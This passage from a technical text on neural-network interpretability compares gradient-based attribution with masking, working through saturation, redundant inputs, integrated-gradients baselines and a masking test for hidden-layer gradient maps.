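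The researchers also altered the routes through six of the models by multiplying the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2. They used the unaltered model to predict how the gradient profile would shift at the beginning and end of the text. The predicted direction was right in all 24 comparisons, but the shifts were generally smaller than predicted, and four were too small to distinguish from zero.

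### Why a derivative and a deletion can disagree

Four small hidden features show how the two measures come apart. Here masking means setting an input to zero, and the table gives the size of the change in the feature:

| Feature | Input | Gradient | Masking one input at a time | Masking all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x_1, 1)$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | (5, 4.9) | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 5 |
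| $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(20 - x_1)$ | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The first feature is the same function as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the earlier example of a saturated (levelled-off) output.

The second and third features have redundant inputs. In the second, the maximum, masking $x_1$ has almost no effect although its derivative is 1, because $x_2$ then sets the output. In the third, either input alone saturates the sum, so the gradient and single masks both give zero everywhere, and only masking the two inputs together shows that the feature depends on them. A passage of 53 tokens has 1,378 pairs, so testing them all soon takes a lot of compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the same problem inside networks, where removing one component may change nothing because another compensates.

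The fourth feature responds only to very dark pixels. If no training image has a pixel value below 50, the feature is always off for images like these, and the zero gradient is correct. A black mask switches the feature on, so the large masking effect measures how the network responds to black squares rather than the role of the original pixel. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that masked images are still partly implausible and that different replacements give different results. An all-zero embedding raises the same concern, because it is not normally the embedding of any word.

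### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients, which ranked concepts best in the layer-to-layer test on ResNet-50, deals with saturation by averaging the derivative along a straight path from a baseline $\bar x$, which represents absence, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - \bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar x + \alpha(x - \bar x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

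The formula applies to a hidden layer when $f$ is one feature or a weighted sum of features. The values for all the inputs add up to $f(x) - f(\bar x)$.

Let the baseline for the saturated feature be 0. The derivative is 1 while the input rises from 0 to 1, then 0 while it rises from 1 to 2, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the same as the effect of deletion.

The result depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1, the whole path lies in the flat region and the result is 0. With a baseline of −1, it is 2. All three results are correct, but each is relative to a different baseline. In images, a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if the network recognises an animal by its black nose.

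Integrated gradients handles redundancy well in some cases but not all. With a baseline of zero, it divides $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ sensibly, giving each input 0.5. For the maximum, it gives (5, 0), because $x_1$ is the larger input all along the path. The feature that detects dark pixels gets −20, because the path passes through the same unfamiliar black values as the mask.

Derivatives can also cancel along the path. The feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 at $x = 2$. Its derivative there is −1, but integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 and deletion both give zero. A zero from either method therefore doesn't rule out strong sensitivity at the actual input.

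### A masking test for a hidden layer

Masking can test a gradient map at any hidden layer, not only for BERT's embeddings. Let $h(x)$ be the layer's features and $x^{(-i)}$ the input with position $i$ masked. The effect of the mask is

$$D_i = \big\lVert h(x^{(-i)}) - h(x) \big\rVert_2$$

Repeating this for every position gives $D$, which can be compared with the gradient map for the same input by rank correlation. Averaging the correlations over inputs avoids the false agreement that can come from comparing averaged profiles. The gradient map should use the L2 norm over the same features, so that a difference in reduction is not mistaken for a failure of the gradient.

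One complication is that masking changes some positions more than others. In the three-input network with $x = (1, 2, 4)$, silencing the third frame is a change of 4, while silencing the first is a change of 1. For the whole layer, the results are:

| Measure | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the gradient | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| The same, multiplied by loudness | 2 | 4 | 5.66 |
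| Measured change after masking | 2 | 3.61 | 4.47 |

The gradient alone has a rank correlation of −0.87 with the masking results. Multiplying it by loudness raises the correlation to 1, because the gradient correctly gave the effect per unit of change, but masking changed the frames by different amounts. The remaining differences in frames 2 and 3 arise because masking switches off a ReLU.

When a position holds several numbers, let $\delta_i$ be the list of changes that the mask makes there and $J_i$ the corresponding columns of the Jacobian. The prediction to compare with $D_i$ is then $\lVert J_i \delta_i \rVert_2$, which forward-mode differentiation can compute in one pass per position. Researchers can check their code by moving the input only 1 per cent of the way towards the mask. The features should move by about 1 per cent of the prediction, unless a ReLU switches on or off. If they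 don't, the code probably has an error, such as summing the features before taking the norm.

Filling the masked region with several replacements, such as a blurred patch, an average colour and a patch from another image, would show how much the result depends on the choice of replacement. The test should also include a network with random weights. In many networks, both the gradient and the effect of masking shrink with distance from the chosen hidden position, so the two maps can correlate strongly even before training. Comparing only input positions at the same distance from that hidden position would remove much of this shared pattern.
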